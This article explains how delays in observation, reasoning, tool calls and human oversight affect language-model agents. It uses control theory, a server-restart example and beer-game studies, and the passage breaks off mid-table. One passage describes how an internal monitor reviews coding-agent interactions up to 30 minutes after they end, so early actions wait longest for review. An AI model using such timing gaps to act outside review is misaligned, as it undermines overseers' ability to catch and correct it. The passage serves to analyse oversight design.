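# Agents acting on stale world models and the hazards of delayed feedback

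## Where delay enters an agent's decisions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, which is roughly the definition in Russell and Norvig's textbook. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar et al., 2025) adds that an agent has a world model, an abstract interpretation of its environment. In the broadest sense, a world model is whatever the agent holds about the state of the world and uses to choose its actions. A thermostat's world model is a single temperature reading. A present-day AI system's world model includes the text it was trained on, the notes it has saved and the page it opened a second ago.

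Every agent's world model describes its environment as it was when the agent last observed it, and the agent's actions take effect later still. This delay does no harm if little changes in between, but if much changes, the agent may correct an error that has already gone away or miss one that has just appeared. The people who supervise the agent are further behind, because they see a record of what it has already done.

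### The feedback loop

Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system near a desired state. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the companion site to a textbook by Åström and Murray, presents the field's central idea as a loop of sensing, computation and actuation. An agent runs the same loop when it observes, decides, acts and observes the result. A control textbook from Pearson distinguishes closed-loop controllers, which measure the output they are trying to control and use that measurement to compute their next action, from open-loop controllers, which do not.

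A heating timer is open-loop, so whoever sets it has to guess the weather, the draught under the door and the number of people in the room, and a wrong guess goes uncorrected all day. A thermostat needs none of these guesses because it measures how far the room is from the desired temperature and supplies heat until the gap closes, whatever caused it. Feedback can therefore correct errors whose causes a fixed plan would have had to anticipate, because it only has to detect their effect. *Chapter three*, a University of Sheffield course page on control, gives the same reason for using feedback, which is that some influences on a system cannot be measured, modelled or predicted.

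Feedback also has drawbacks. It carries sensor noise into the system, and a badly designed loop can become unstable, so that corrections push the system further from its target. Feedback helps only if the measurement still describes the system's state when the action takes effect.

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and, by itself, only produces text. It becomes a language-model agent when software around it lets its output change something. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats the agent as a configured system, with a model, an environment and a harness between them. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, carries out its requests and enforces limits on them. The model chooses a step, calls an operation, observes the result and bases its next step on that result.

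A tool call is a model's request for an operation, such as a web search or a database query. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request, and other software executes it and returns the result. Every tool call is therefore a round trip that takes time.

The results an agent gets back go into the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Many agents can also consult a memory, meaning files or a database outside the window. The training data contain little or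 nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff.

### One repair, minute by minute

Suppose an online shop runs on two servers, A and B, and a language-model agent must keep them up. A monitoring program checks both servers every ten minutes and writes the results to a status page.

| Clock | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 13:57:00 | Server B stops answering requests | |
| 13:58:00 | The monitoring program checks the servers and rewrites the status page | 1 min until anything records the failure |
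| 14:02:00 | The agent reads the status page | 4 min, the age of the page on reading |
| 14:02:40 | The model finishes reasoning and calls a tool that searches old error records | 40 s of reasoning time |
| 14:03:50 | The search returns: the server ran out of memory | 70 s of tool time |
| 14:04:10 | The model decides on a restart and issues the command | 20 s of reasoning time |
| 14:04:12 | The hosting company's system replies that it has accepted the command | 2 s until the agent has a reply |
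| 14:04:40 | The restart takes effect | 30 s of execution gap, counted from the decision |
| 14:08:00 | The next status page shows server B running, and the agent reads it | 3 min 20 s until the agent sees the result |
| 15:04:40 | A person opens the agent's log | 1 h since the restart |
| 15:14:40 | The person withdraws the faulty software release that had used up the memory | 10 min to understand, decide and act |

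The restart took effect 7 minutes and 40 seconds after the failure. This is the agent's response delay, the time from a change in the world until an action responding to it takes effect. The status page accounted for 5 minutes of the delay, reasoning and the search for 2 minutes and 10 seconds, and the hosting company's queue for the remaining 30 seconds.

The shop stayed open during all this. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's environment keeps changing while a module computes. The robot stutters if its program stops until a slow model answers, but may act on stale data if the program carries on. In the shop, customers likewise keep ordering while the model computes, and server B might recover without help.

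Some of what the agent relied on was much older than anything in the table. Suppose the date is 1 December 2026 and the agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which has a cutoff of June 2026 according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. What it learned in training about the hosting company's commands is then at least five months old. Suppose it also has a note, saved three weeks earlier, that server A holds the spare copy of the order database. The agent didn't check whether either was still correct during the repair.

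### Four delays and their sizes

The longest delay comes from training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists training data up to January 2026, a release on 9 June 2026 and retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027. The model's newest training data was therefore more than four months old at release and will be more than sixteen months old on the earliest possible retirement date. The intervals are almost the same for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, a launch on AWS on 8 September and an end of life no earlier than 8 September 2027. Older models lag further. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, when it listed Fable 5.

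Information in an agent's context or memory has no typical age. A tool result may be a second old when the model reads it, but it keeps ageing in the context window until the task ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run engineering work for days, so an observation from the first hour may still guide a decision on the third day. A note saved in memory may be older than the task.

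A page that an agent has just fetched may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool caches pages and may not return the latest version, but the tool does attach a retrieval time to each result. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT*, results from the company's stored index may lack the exact time of indexing, so the agent may not know how old the text is. When the context window fills up during a long task, the harness can replace earlier parts with a summary, which may keep a fact but omit when the agent read it.

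Reasoning and tool calls take anywhere from a fraction of a second to minutes. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) puts one lookup in a networked memory store at 50 to 200 milliseconds. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a request to a model for a single tool call took about a second, and a whole simulated service task of about forty turns took a median of about two minutes. In *SPORK* (2026), calls to search the web and open pages took a median of a little over a second, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more, like the slow search in the shop.

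Little useful work happens during the delays in an agent's turn. *Exstill* (2026) divides the turn into reading, reasoning and acting, and notes that the harness cannot call a tool until the model has written out the arguments. Researchers differ on which part of the wait matters most. *SPORK* describes tool latency as dominant, although tools take between 16 and 37 percent of the total time in its own figures. *ETA* (2026) argues that the tool is often not the bottleneck for agents that reason at length. *Timely Machine* (2026) treats tool time and model time as often similar, with a ratio that can vary greatly from step to step and is not known beforehand. This last view is the safest one for planning around the delay.

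Oversight delay is the time an overseer needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and make the intervention take effect. Usually, only the delays from training and old memories are longer. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents it uses internally. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion and alerts staff, who can then investigate. The 30 minutes cover only the automated review and start when the interaction ends, so the earliest actions in a long interaction wait longest for review.

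Overseers can avoid much of this wait by checking actions before they run, but then the agent has to wait for approval. In *Reinforced Agent*, adding a second model to review tool calls raised the median task time from about two minutes to more than four. This wait is part of the execution gap, so the world can change during it.

### Old, false and late

The age of a piece of information is the time since somebody or something last checked it against the world. Engineers who study communication networks use a similar measure called age of information, which *Information Latency* (2026) defines as the time since the most recently received update was generated. Because age is measured from when the update was generated, the status page was already four minutes old at 14:02:00, although it was new to the agent.

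Information is stale when it is no longer true, or no longer a sound basis for the action at hand. Old information is not necessarily stale. The shop's street address may still be correct after ten years, while a count of customers at the checkout goes stale in seconds, because addresses change much less often. Suppose server B had recovered by itself at 14:03:00. When the restart took effect, the agent's observation would have been 6 minutes and 40 seconds old, but its belief would have been wrong for only 1 minute and 40 seconds. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) proposes a measure based on how long the receiver's information has been wrong. The penalty is zero while the information is accurate, however old it is, and grows for as long as the information stays wrong.

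False information, unlike stale information, was never true. For example, the monitoring program might have had the wrong network address for server B and reported a failure that never happened. Reloading the page would then produce the same error. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026), a test for agents that answer questions about changing business data, separates the two cases by checking whether each wrong answer was correct when the agent's data were last refreshed. If it was, the answer counts as a freshness error; otherwise, it counts as a reasoning error. The test uses simulated records that are correct by construction. In a working company, the second category would also include errors caused by faulty sources, which better reasoning would not always fix.

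True information can also come too late. Suppose that at 14:05:00 the hosting company sends a message saying that a backup is running on server B and the server should not be restarted. The message is accurate and only seconds old, but it arrives 20 seconds after the restart. Checking its age would not reveal the problem. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) notes that fresh, accurate information can still have limited value if it does not contribute to the goal. Whether a message is too late depends on the decision it informs. This one arrives too late to prevent the restart, but in time for the decision to run the backup again.

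### Seeing, doing and learning the result

Delays also differ by where they occur in the agent's decision loop. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, distinguish three kinds, a classification that *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) takes from a 2003 paper by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. With an observation delay, the agent sees a past state of the world. With an action delay, its choice takes effect some steps later. With a reward delay, the score for an action arrives later. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) illustrates the first two with a car at high speed, whose perception system needs time to interpret the scene and whose controls need time to respond after a decision. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*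 (2025) adds an inference delay, the time the agent spends working out what to do.

Only the total of observation, inference and execution delay matters for choosing an action. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, likewise treats observation and execution delays as equivalent and additive. In the shop example, the server has had 6 minutes and 40 seconds to change between the monitoring program's check and the restart, regardless of how much of that delay came from an old page and how much from a slow queue.

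Where the delay enters matters to anyone trying to shorten it. An instantaneous model would have saved the shop one minute, while a status page rewritten every minute would have reduced the age of the observation by at least three. Irregular delays cause another problem, which the total delay does not measure. Observations can arrive out of order or several at once, so the last to arrive may not be the most recent.

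A language-model agent learns the results of its actions through its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes how, after each action, the harness appends the action and the environment's response to the context, and the environment also returns a flag for success or failure. In the shop, the reply at 14:04:12 indicated success, but it confirmed only that a command had been delivered. Evidence that server B was running came almost four minutes later. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists other ways such feedback can be misleading: it may be partial or outdated, or come from an environment that differs from the real one, as a test copy of the shop would. The human verdict, that restarts treated the symptom and the software release was at fault, took effect 70 minutes after the restart. By then the agent could have restarted the server several more times, and some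 actions can't be undone.

Between 14:04:40 and 14:08:00, the status page still shows server B as down, although the agent has already dealt with it. An agent that relies on the page alone will restart a working server. To judge the shop's current state, the agent needs both the old page and a list of the actions it has taken since. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this combination an augmented state.

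## How a late correction makes things worse

Suppose someone steps into a shower and finds the water too cold. They turn the tap towards hot, but the warmer water takes four seconds to travel up the pipe, so they feel no change and turn the tap further two more times. After the delay, the combined effect of all three turns makes the water far too hot. They turn the tap back, but the cooler water takes just as long to arrive, so they overshoot again. Each turn would be right for the water they feel, but that water left the tap four seconds earlier.

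The agent in the online shop risks the same mistake while the status page still lists server B as down after the restart. How bad the mistake gets depends on how long the delay lasts and how strongly the agent reacts.

### The delayed-correction equation

Let x(t) be the error at time t, here the number of degrees by which the water at the shower head is too hot. The person turns the tap at a speed proportional to the error they feel, and each turn reaches the shower head after the delay τ. The error then changes at the rate

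x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

The gain k measures how strongly the person reacts. At a gain of 0.1 per second, they respond to water that is 10 degrees too hot by cooling the mix by 1 degree per second. The minus sign means that the correction opposes the error, but that error is τ seconds old.

*Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) identifies this as a special case of the well-studied Hayes equation. The behaviour depends only on the product kτ, so halving the delay has the same effect on stability as halving the gain. Haskovec's *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) lists the possible outcomes, and the table applies them to the four-second shower.

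| kτ | What the error does | Gain in the four-second shower |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | Settles smoothly, without overshooting | Up to 0.09 per second |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | Swings from too hot to too cold, less each time | 0.09 to 0.39 per second |
| Exactly π/2 | Can swing for ever at the same size | 0.39 per second |
| Above π/2 | Swings more and more widely | Above 0.39 per second |

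To see where 1/e comes from, suppose that the error shrinks smoothly at some rate r. Because the error the person feels is out of date, it is too large by a factor of e^(rτ), so they push harder than the present error warrants. The error can keep shrinking at rate r only if r = k·e^(rτ), or k = r·e^(−rτ). The right-hand side of the second equation is largest when r = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ). If k is larger than that, no value of r satisfies the equation, and the error must overshoot.

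At the other threshold, kτ = π/2, the equation has a solution in which the error swings steadily with a period of 4τ, or 16 seconds in the four-second shower. The delay is a quarter of that cycle, so the person feels the peak of the error just as the actual error passes through zero. They correct hardest when no correction is needed, which carries the error to an equal peak on the other side. With a lower gain, the corrections are too weak to sustain the swing, and with a higher gain, each peak is larger than the last.

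Appeltans and Michiels (2023) explain in *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL* that forecasting a system with a delay requires its values over the whole of the last delay. In the shower, those values are the temperatures of the water already in the pipe, so the temperature at the shower head does not by itself determine what happens next.

### The same correction in steps

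Language-model agents act in turns, so a version of the equation that advances in steps suits them better:

x(n + 1) = x(n) − k · x(n − d)

At each step, the controller makes a correction equal to a fraction k of the error d steps earlier. Suppose the water has long been 10 degrees too hot, and every few seconds the person adjusts the tap to correct 80 percent of the error they feel. The table shows the error in the water leaving the tap, where negative numbers mean the water is too cold.

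| Adjustment | No delay | One step of delay | Two steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |

The first adjustment is the same in all three columns. With two steps of delay, the person still feels the original water at the second and third adjustments, so they lower the temperature by another 8 degrees each time. At the fourth, they feel water that is 2 degrees too hot and turn the tap down again, although the water leaving it is already 14 degrees too cold. By the thirteenth adjustment, the water is 32 degrees too cold. A gain of 0.8 is excellent without delay, poor with one step of delay and disastrous with two.

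Without delay, the error dies out at any gain between 0 and 2. One step of delay lowers the upper limit to 1, and two steps lower it to about 0.618. The general condition for d steps is

0 < k < 2 · sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

*The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives an equivalent formula with a cosine and credits it to Kuruklis and to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976). Trying the solution x(n) = zⁿ confirms the limit for a one-step delay. It gives z² − z + k = 0, whose roots multiply to k. Once k exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex and each has size √k, so the error swings, and the swings shrink only if k is below 1. For long delays, the general limit is close to π/2 divided by d + ½, which agrees with the continuous equation.

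The same arithmetic applies to training neural networks. Engineers can use their hardware fully by spreading a network's layers over many processors and letting each correction arrive some steps after the calculation it is based on. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulated a simple case with ten steps of delay, in which a gain of 0.2, above the formula's limit of about 0.15, diverged quickly. The boundary between convergence and divergence also followed the formula in a regression problem with 12 dimensions.

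### Phase margin and delay margin

Most real loops are more complicated than the shower. To find how much delay a loop can tolerate, engineers usually consider an error that rises and falls in a steady wave and calculate the size and timing of the loop's correction. At the crossover frequency, ω_c, the correction is exactly as large as the error. If it also arrives half a cycle late, it adds to the error instead of cancelling it, and the wave sustains itself.

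The phase margin φ_m is the additional lag, measured as an angle, that would bring the loop to this point. A delay of τ adds a lag of ω_c·τ. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, accordingly compute the delay margin, the longest extra delay up to which the loop stays stable, as

delay margin = φ_m / ω_c

with the smallest such value deciding if the loop has several crossover frequencies. In the shower equation, the crossover frequency equals k. The tap adds up corrections over time, which already costs a quarter of a cycle, so another quarter (π/2) remains. The delay margin is therefore π/(2k), as before.

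A fast controller tolerates less delay than a slow one. If two loops have the same phase margin but one reacts ten times as fast, it tolerates only a tenth of the delay. The lecture slides *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (Automatic Control LTH, Lund University, 2019) give designers a corresponding rule of thumb, which is to keep the crossover frequency below about 1.6 divided by the delay.

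Even a stable loop can make some disturbances worse. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein 2003, from a 1989 lecture) explains this with a result by Hendrik Bode. For a process that is stable by itself, feedback reduces disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others, and on a logarithmic scale the two effects cancel exactly. The shower escapes this trade-off only when there is no delay, because the idealised tap then responds at any frequency. At kτ = 1/e, where the error settles without overshooting, the shower equation implies that disturbances repeating every six delays grow by about 39 percent. If a neighbour's use of hot water made the shower temperature rise and fall every 24 seconds, the person would do better to leave the tap alone.

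### Errors that grow by themselves

Cold water stays equally cold if nobody touches the tap. Some errors shrink without help, and according to *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016), natural decay never makes a stable delayed correction unstable. But other errors grow. Overloaded servers drop requests, for example, and customers' programs repeat them, which increases the load. If such an error grows at a rate a in proportion to its size, the equation becomes

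x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

The gain now has a lower limit as well as an upper one. It must exceed a, or the correction will be too weak to overcome the growth. The upper limit is the gain at which a steady wave of some frequency ω fits the equation, which requires k·cos(ωτ) = a and k·sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing the second condition by the first gives

tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (aτ)

For angles between zero and a quarter of a cycle, the left-hand side is greater than 1, so a solution exists in that range only if aτ is below 1. When aτ is 0.5, any gain between a and about 2.5a stabilises the process. When aτ is 0.9, the gain must lie between a and 1.17a. Once aτ reaches 1, proportional correction cannot stabilise the process at any gain.

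The limit is easier to apply when stated in doubling times. An error that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. With the shop agent's delay of 7 minutes and 40 seconds, proportional correction could not contain a fault that doubles in less than about 5 minutes and 20 seconds.

More elaborate controllers can do better, but Middleton and Miller proved that no fixed linear controller can cope with every delay from zero to a maximum above 2/a, or about 2.9 doublings. They add that a controller close to this limit may be too fragile for practical use. If the delay is known, a controller with a good model of the process can go further by predicting, and one that varies its rule over time can in theory tolerate any delay.

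Engineers prefer to stay far inside these limits. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) puts the worst amplification of disturbances at no less than e^(aτ) and recommends keeping aτ below 0.33, which limits the delay to about half the doubling time. Åström applies this rule to balancing a stick on a hand. Short sticks fall faster than long ones, so a person, whose nervous system has a lag of 0.07 seconds, needs a stick longer than about half a metre. A camera-based controller with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance a stick of 4 centimetres. Stein reached nearly the same length for people from the range of frequencies at which a person can respond, finding that control becomes much harder below a foot and a half (about 46 centimetres).

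### People and language models in the beer game

The beer distribution game tests how people handle such delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A shipment typically takes two weeks.

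John Sterman's 1989 study of the game found that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a shop is 4 kegs short, and its owner orders 4 extra. A week later nothing has arrived and the shelf is still 4 kegs short, so the owner orders 4 more. The first order fills the gap and the second becomes surplus. If the owner keeps correcting the whole visible error each week, the shelf swings indefinitely between 4 kegs short and 4 over. This is the step equation with one step of delay, at its limiting gain of 1. An owner who counts outstanding orders as stock faces no delay, because each order enters the count immediately.

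In the full game, every firm also treats its customer's overreaction as genuine demand, so the swings grow from the retailer to the factory, which economists call the bullwhip effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that in Croson and Donohue's 2006 experiments, letting players see one another's inventory reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. They ran each set-up 30 times over 25 weeks and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Earlier models had roughly double the students' costs. Newer ones did better without any special help. GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 33 percent, and Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, reduced them by 77 percent. But results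 still varied widely between identical games, as the table shows. The spread is the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

| Agents | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Differences between runs grew over the weeks and were larger closer to the factory, even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so changes in demand could not explain them. The agents produced slightly different orders from the same information, and the delays and the chain of firms carried these differences forward. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the models decide, including a tendency to neglect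 orders already on the way. Giving the agents figures for those orders helped little and often made the swings worse.

The training is the best evidence that delay alone does not cause the problem. It rewarded each order based on the costs from that week to the end of the game, so late consequences counted. The mean cost fell by 40 percent and the spread halved, even though the shipping delays stayed the same. The result comes from one small model in one game, and GPT-5 mini is no longer recent, so we can infer little about current agents from the exact costs.

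### Lower gain and waiting

A controller that cannot predict can still avoid growing swings by reacting more weakly. Yang and colleagues did this for neural networks by making the step size inversely proportional to the delay. But recovery is then slower. In the shower equation, the error dies away fastest at kτ = 1/e, and even then each tenfold reduction takes at least about 2.3 delays. A weaker reaction also leaves more of any slow disturbance uncorrected. If an error grows by itself, reacting too weakly lets it keep growing, because the gain must at least match the growth rate to stop it.

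The alternative is to act once and then wait until the effect is visible. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied people who operated a mechanical hand through a delayed connection. Without being told to, the operators tended to make a small movement and wait to see its result before making the next, a strategy that became known as move-and-wait. It works because each correction has taken effect before the operator decides on another. In the step equation, each full wait becomes one step without delay, so the gain may again be anything below 2.

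Move-and-wait adds about one delay per movement. With a three-second delay, a task with ten movements includes about 30 seconds of waiting, and anything that goes wrong during a wait goes uncorrected until the wait ends. The operator also has to know when the wait is over. In the shop, it ends when the next status page appears, not when the hosting company accepts the command.

Waiting does not stop an error from growing. If the error doubles during each wait, it will be twice as large when the correction takes effect as it was when the operator measured it, so the operator has to predict that growth to choose the right correction.

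### Where the equation fits software agents poorly

The equation suits actions that an agent can make larger or smaller, such as ordering stock, adding servers or changing a price. It is less suited to all-or-nothing actions, such as restarting a server. For these, a lower gain has to mean acting less often or requiring stronger evidence first.

Real actions also have limits. A tap can turn only so far, so a badly tuned shower would end up switching between fully hot and fully cold, rather than swinging ever more widely as in the equation. Long and colleagues deliberately limited each agent's orders with a fixed budget. Costs fell by 25 percent with GPT-5 mini and 41 percent with Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent with the steadier Qwen-3 4B. But limits are dangerous when an error grows by itself. Stein warns that feedback stabilises such a process only locally, so the controller cannot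 bring the error back once it is too large for the strongest available correction.

The delay in the equation is constant, while an agent's delay changes from turn to turn. *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) gives an extreme case in which the delay grows by one step at every step, so the output is the first input repeated forever. An agent that reads a status page once and relies on it for the rest of a task is in the same position. It no longer has feedback, and lowering its gain would not restore that feedback.

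Suppose an agent bases its corrections on a running average in which older readings count exponentially less. Haskovec cites a result that puts the limit for smooth settling at a gain of 1/4 divided by the average age of the readings. This is stricter than the limit for a fixed delay, which is 1/e divided by the delay. With the running average, however, the swings die out at any gain, because the average always includes some fresh information.

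A language model does not have a fixed gain. The agents in the beer game gave different orders in identical situations, and an agent may also account for an earlier action that has not yet taken effect, which the controller in the equation cannot do. Some failures do not involve repeated correction. The damage in the 2025 AWS outage began when one late process applied an outdated plan, which no choice of gain would have prevented.

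## Acting on a prediction of the present

The person in the shower could avoid overshooting by keeping track of the adjustments they have made but not yet felt. If the water they feel is 10 degrees too hot, but they have turned the tap down by 8 degrees since that water left it, the water leaving the tap now is 2 degrees too hot, and they need to turn it down by only 2 more.

The table repeats the earlier example, with two steps of delay and a gain of 0.8, for a person who keeps count.

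| Adjustment | Error felt | Turns not yet felt | Estimated error at the tap | Correction | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | −8 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 | −9.6 | 0.4 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.92 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

The last column matches the one for a shower without delay. With the same gain, the water previously became 32 degrees too cold. Water at the right temperature still reaches the person two steps late, but they no longer overcorrect while they wait.

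### The Smith predictor

The engineer Otto Smith turned this idea into a general controller in 1957. The Smith predictor runs a model of the process beside the real one, as follows:

1. The controller sends every command both to the real process and to a model of the process without its delay.
2. It chooses the next command from the model's output, which responds at once.
3. It also holds back a copy of the model's output for a time τ and compares the copy with the latest measurement. Both now describe the same past moment.
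4. It adds any difference between them to the model's present output, which corrects for errors in the model and for outside disturbances.

If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the process, the difference is always zero. The controller then effectively steers the model, and the real process follows τ later.

Appeltans and Michiels give the formula in terms of transfer functions, which describe how a process or controller changes a signal of the form e^(st). Let H₀(s) be the process without its delay, e^(−sτ) the delay, and C(s) a controller designed as if there were no delay. The Smith predictor is then

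C′(s) = C(s) / (1 + C(s)·H₀(s) − C(s)·H₀(s)·e^(−sτ))

Connecting it to the real process gives a loop whose response to a change of target is

C(s)·H₀(s) / (1 + C(s)·H₀(s)) · e^(−sτ)

A loop is stable if every s that makes the denominator zero has a negative real part. With the ordinary controller C, the denominator is 1 + C(s)·H₀(s)·e^(−sτ), and the delay in it causes the swings described earlier. With the predictor, the delay appears only as a factor outside the fraction. It postpones the response but does not affect stability, so a gain that works without delay also works with it.

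In a simulation from *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020), a conventional controller responded slowly and oscillated, while a Smith predictor followed the target more closely. When the simulated process differed from the predictor's model, the predictor performed slightly worse than before but still performed better than the conventional controller.

### Processes that run away

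The plain Smith predictor fails when errors grow by themselves, because nothing resets its model. Suppose the model starts with a small error e₀. In a process that grows at rate a, the gap between process and model is e₀·e^(at) at time t. Step 4 corrects the model's output by the gap as it was τ ago, so the estimate of the present is still wrong by

e₀ · e^(at) · (1 − e^(−aτ))

This error grows without limit, whatever commands the controller sends. In a process that settles by itself, a is negative and the error dies away. In the shower, a is zero, so the error stays constant and the correction removes it completely. In *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022) found that a controller closely resembling Smith's also could not stabilise most unstable processes, but that a controller that kept estimating the full state from the delayed measurements eased this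 limitation.

The state predictor avoids the problem by starting afresh from the latest measurement each time. For a process that obeys x′(t) = a·x(t) + u(t − τ), where u is the command, the state at the moment a new command takes effect will be

x(t + τ) = e^(aτ) · x(t) + ∫ e^(a(t − s)) · u(s) ds, with s running from t − τ to t

The first term carries the measured state forward as if nobody had acted. The second adds the commands already sent, each scaled by how much its effect will have grown by the predicted time.

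For example, suppose an overload on the shop's servers doubles every four minutes, and the agent's total delay is eight minutes. The latest reading shows 100 requests per second too many. Without any action, the excess would reach 400 before a new command could take effect. But an earlier command will remove 120 four minutes after the reading, when the excess has reached 200. The remaining 80 will then double to 160, which is the excess the agent should plan for. If the agent ignored growth, it would subtract 120 from 100 and plan for no excess.

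If the controller responds to this prediction with gain k, the process behaves as if the delay had gone, and any k above a stabilises it. Zvi Artstein's reduction, published in 1982, explains why. The prediction P(t) = x(t + τ) obeys

P′(t) = a · P(t) + u(t)

which contains no delay. A designer can therefore choose a controller for P by any ordinary method. According to Li, Shang and Diagne (2026), in *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design*, engineers had already extended prediction to unstable linear processes, and Artstein's transformation generalised it to nonlinear ones.

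An error in the measured state now grows only for the length of one delay, by a factor of e^(aτ), before a new measurement replaces it. In principle, this removes the limit of 1.44 doubling times that applied to proportional correction.

### A wrong model or a wrong delay

Prediction depends on knowing the growth rate. If the overload doubles every four minutes but the doubling time in the agent's model is set to five, the agent expects an excess of 100 to reach about 300 in eight minutes, when it will reach 400. A longer delay would make this error larger, because the model has to extrapolate further from the old reading.

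The controller must also know the delay. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) notes that most published designs assume exact knowledge of it. In the shower, a person who counts turns over one or three steps when the true delay is two must keep the gain below 0.67, which is only slightly above the limit of 0.62 without counting and far below the limit of 2 with a correct count.

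*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) gives a general safety condition for processes that are stable by themselves. Any mismatch between model and process produces an error that travels round the loop and returns. The loop stays stable if, at every frequency, the error comes back smaller than it started. When only the delay is wrong, by an amount δ, the condition becomes

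|C·H₀ / (1 + C·H₀)| · |1 − e^(−iωδ)| < 1 at every frequency ω

Appeltans and Michiels study such errors using an example with H₀ = 1/(s + 1) and C = s/2 + 2. This controller is stable for delays up to about 1.25 time units without a predictor, and for any delay with an exact predictor. When the assumed delay is wrong, the condition above guarantees stability for errors up to about 1.23, whether the delay is 2 or 200. The predictor in effect replaces a limit on the delay with a nearly equal limit on the error in estimating it.

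Unstable processes leave less room for error in the assumed delay. Karafyllis and Krstic (2012), in *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate*, studied the process x′(t) = x(t) + u(t − 1), where aτ equals 1 and proportional correction therefore fails at every gain. A state predictor with a gain of 2 stabilises it. If the true delay is constant, their method shows that the system is stable for delays from about 0.81 to 1.20. If the delay can vary arbitrarily, their guarantee covers only errors up to about 10 percent, or 4 percent at a gain of 5. They do not know whether varying delays are that much more harmful or their proof is too conservative.

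A software agent's delays vary by much more than these margins, and one search in twenty can take many times longer than the median. Timestamps let the agent calculate the age of each observation instead of assuming it, but it still has to estimate how long its next command will take. Karafyllis and Krstic describe a predictor for delays that vary slowly, but it requires advance knowledge of how the delays will vary.

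### Disturbances during the delay

Even an exact model with the exact delay leaves out whatever happens after the last measurement. Let w(s) be an outside disturbance, such as new customers who add to the overload. At the time the command takes effect, the true state will differ from the prediction by

∫ e^(a(t + τ − s)) · w(s) ds, with s running from t to t + τ

If the disturbance never exceeds W, this error can be as large as

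W · (e^(aτ) − 1) / a

Suppose new customers can add up to 10 requests per second to the shop's excess every minute, and the delay is eight minutes. The possible error then depends on how the excess changes on its own.

| Behaviour of the excess | Largest prediction error after 8 minutes |
|---|---|
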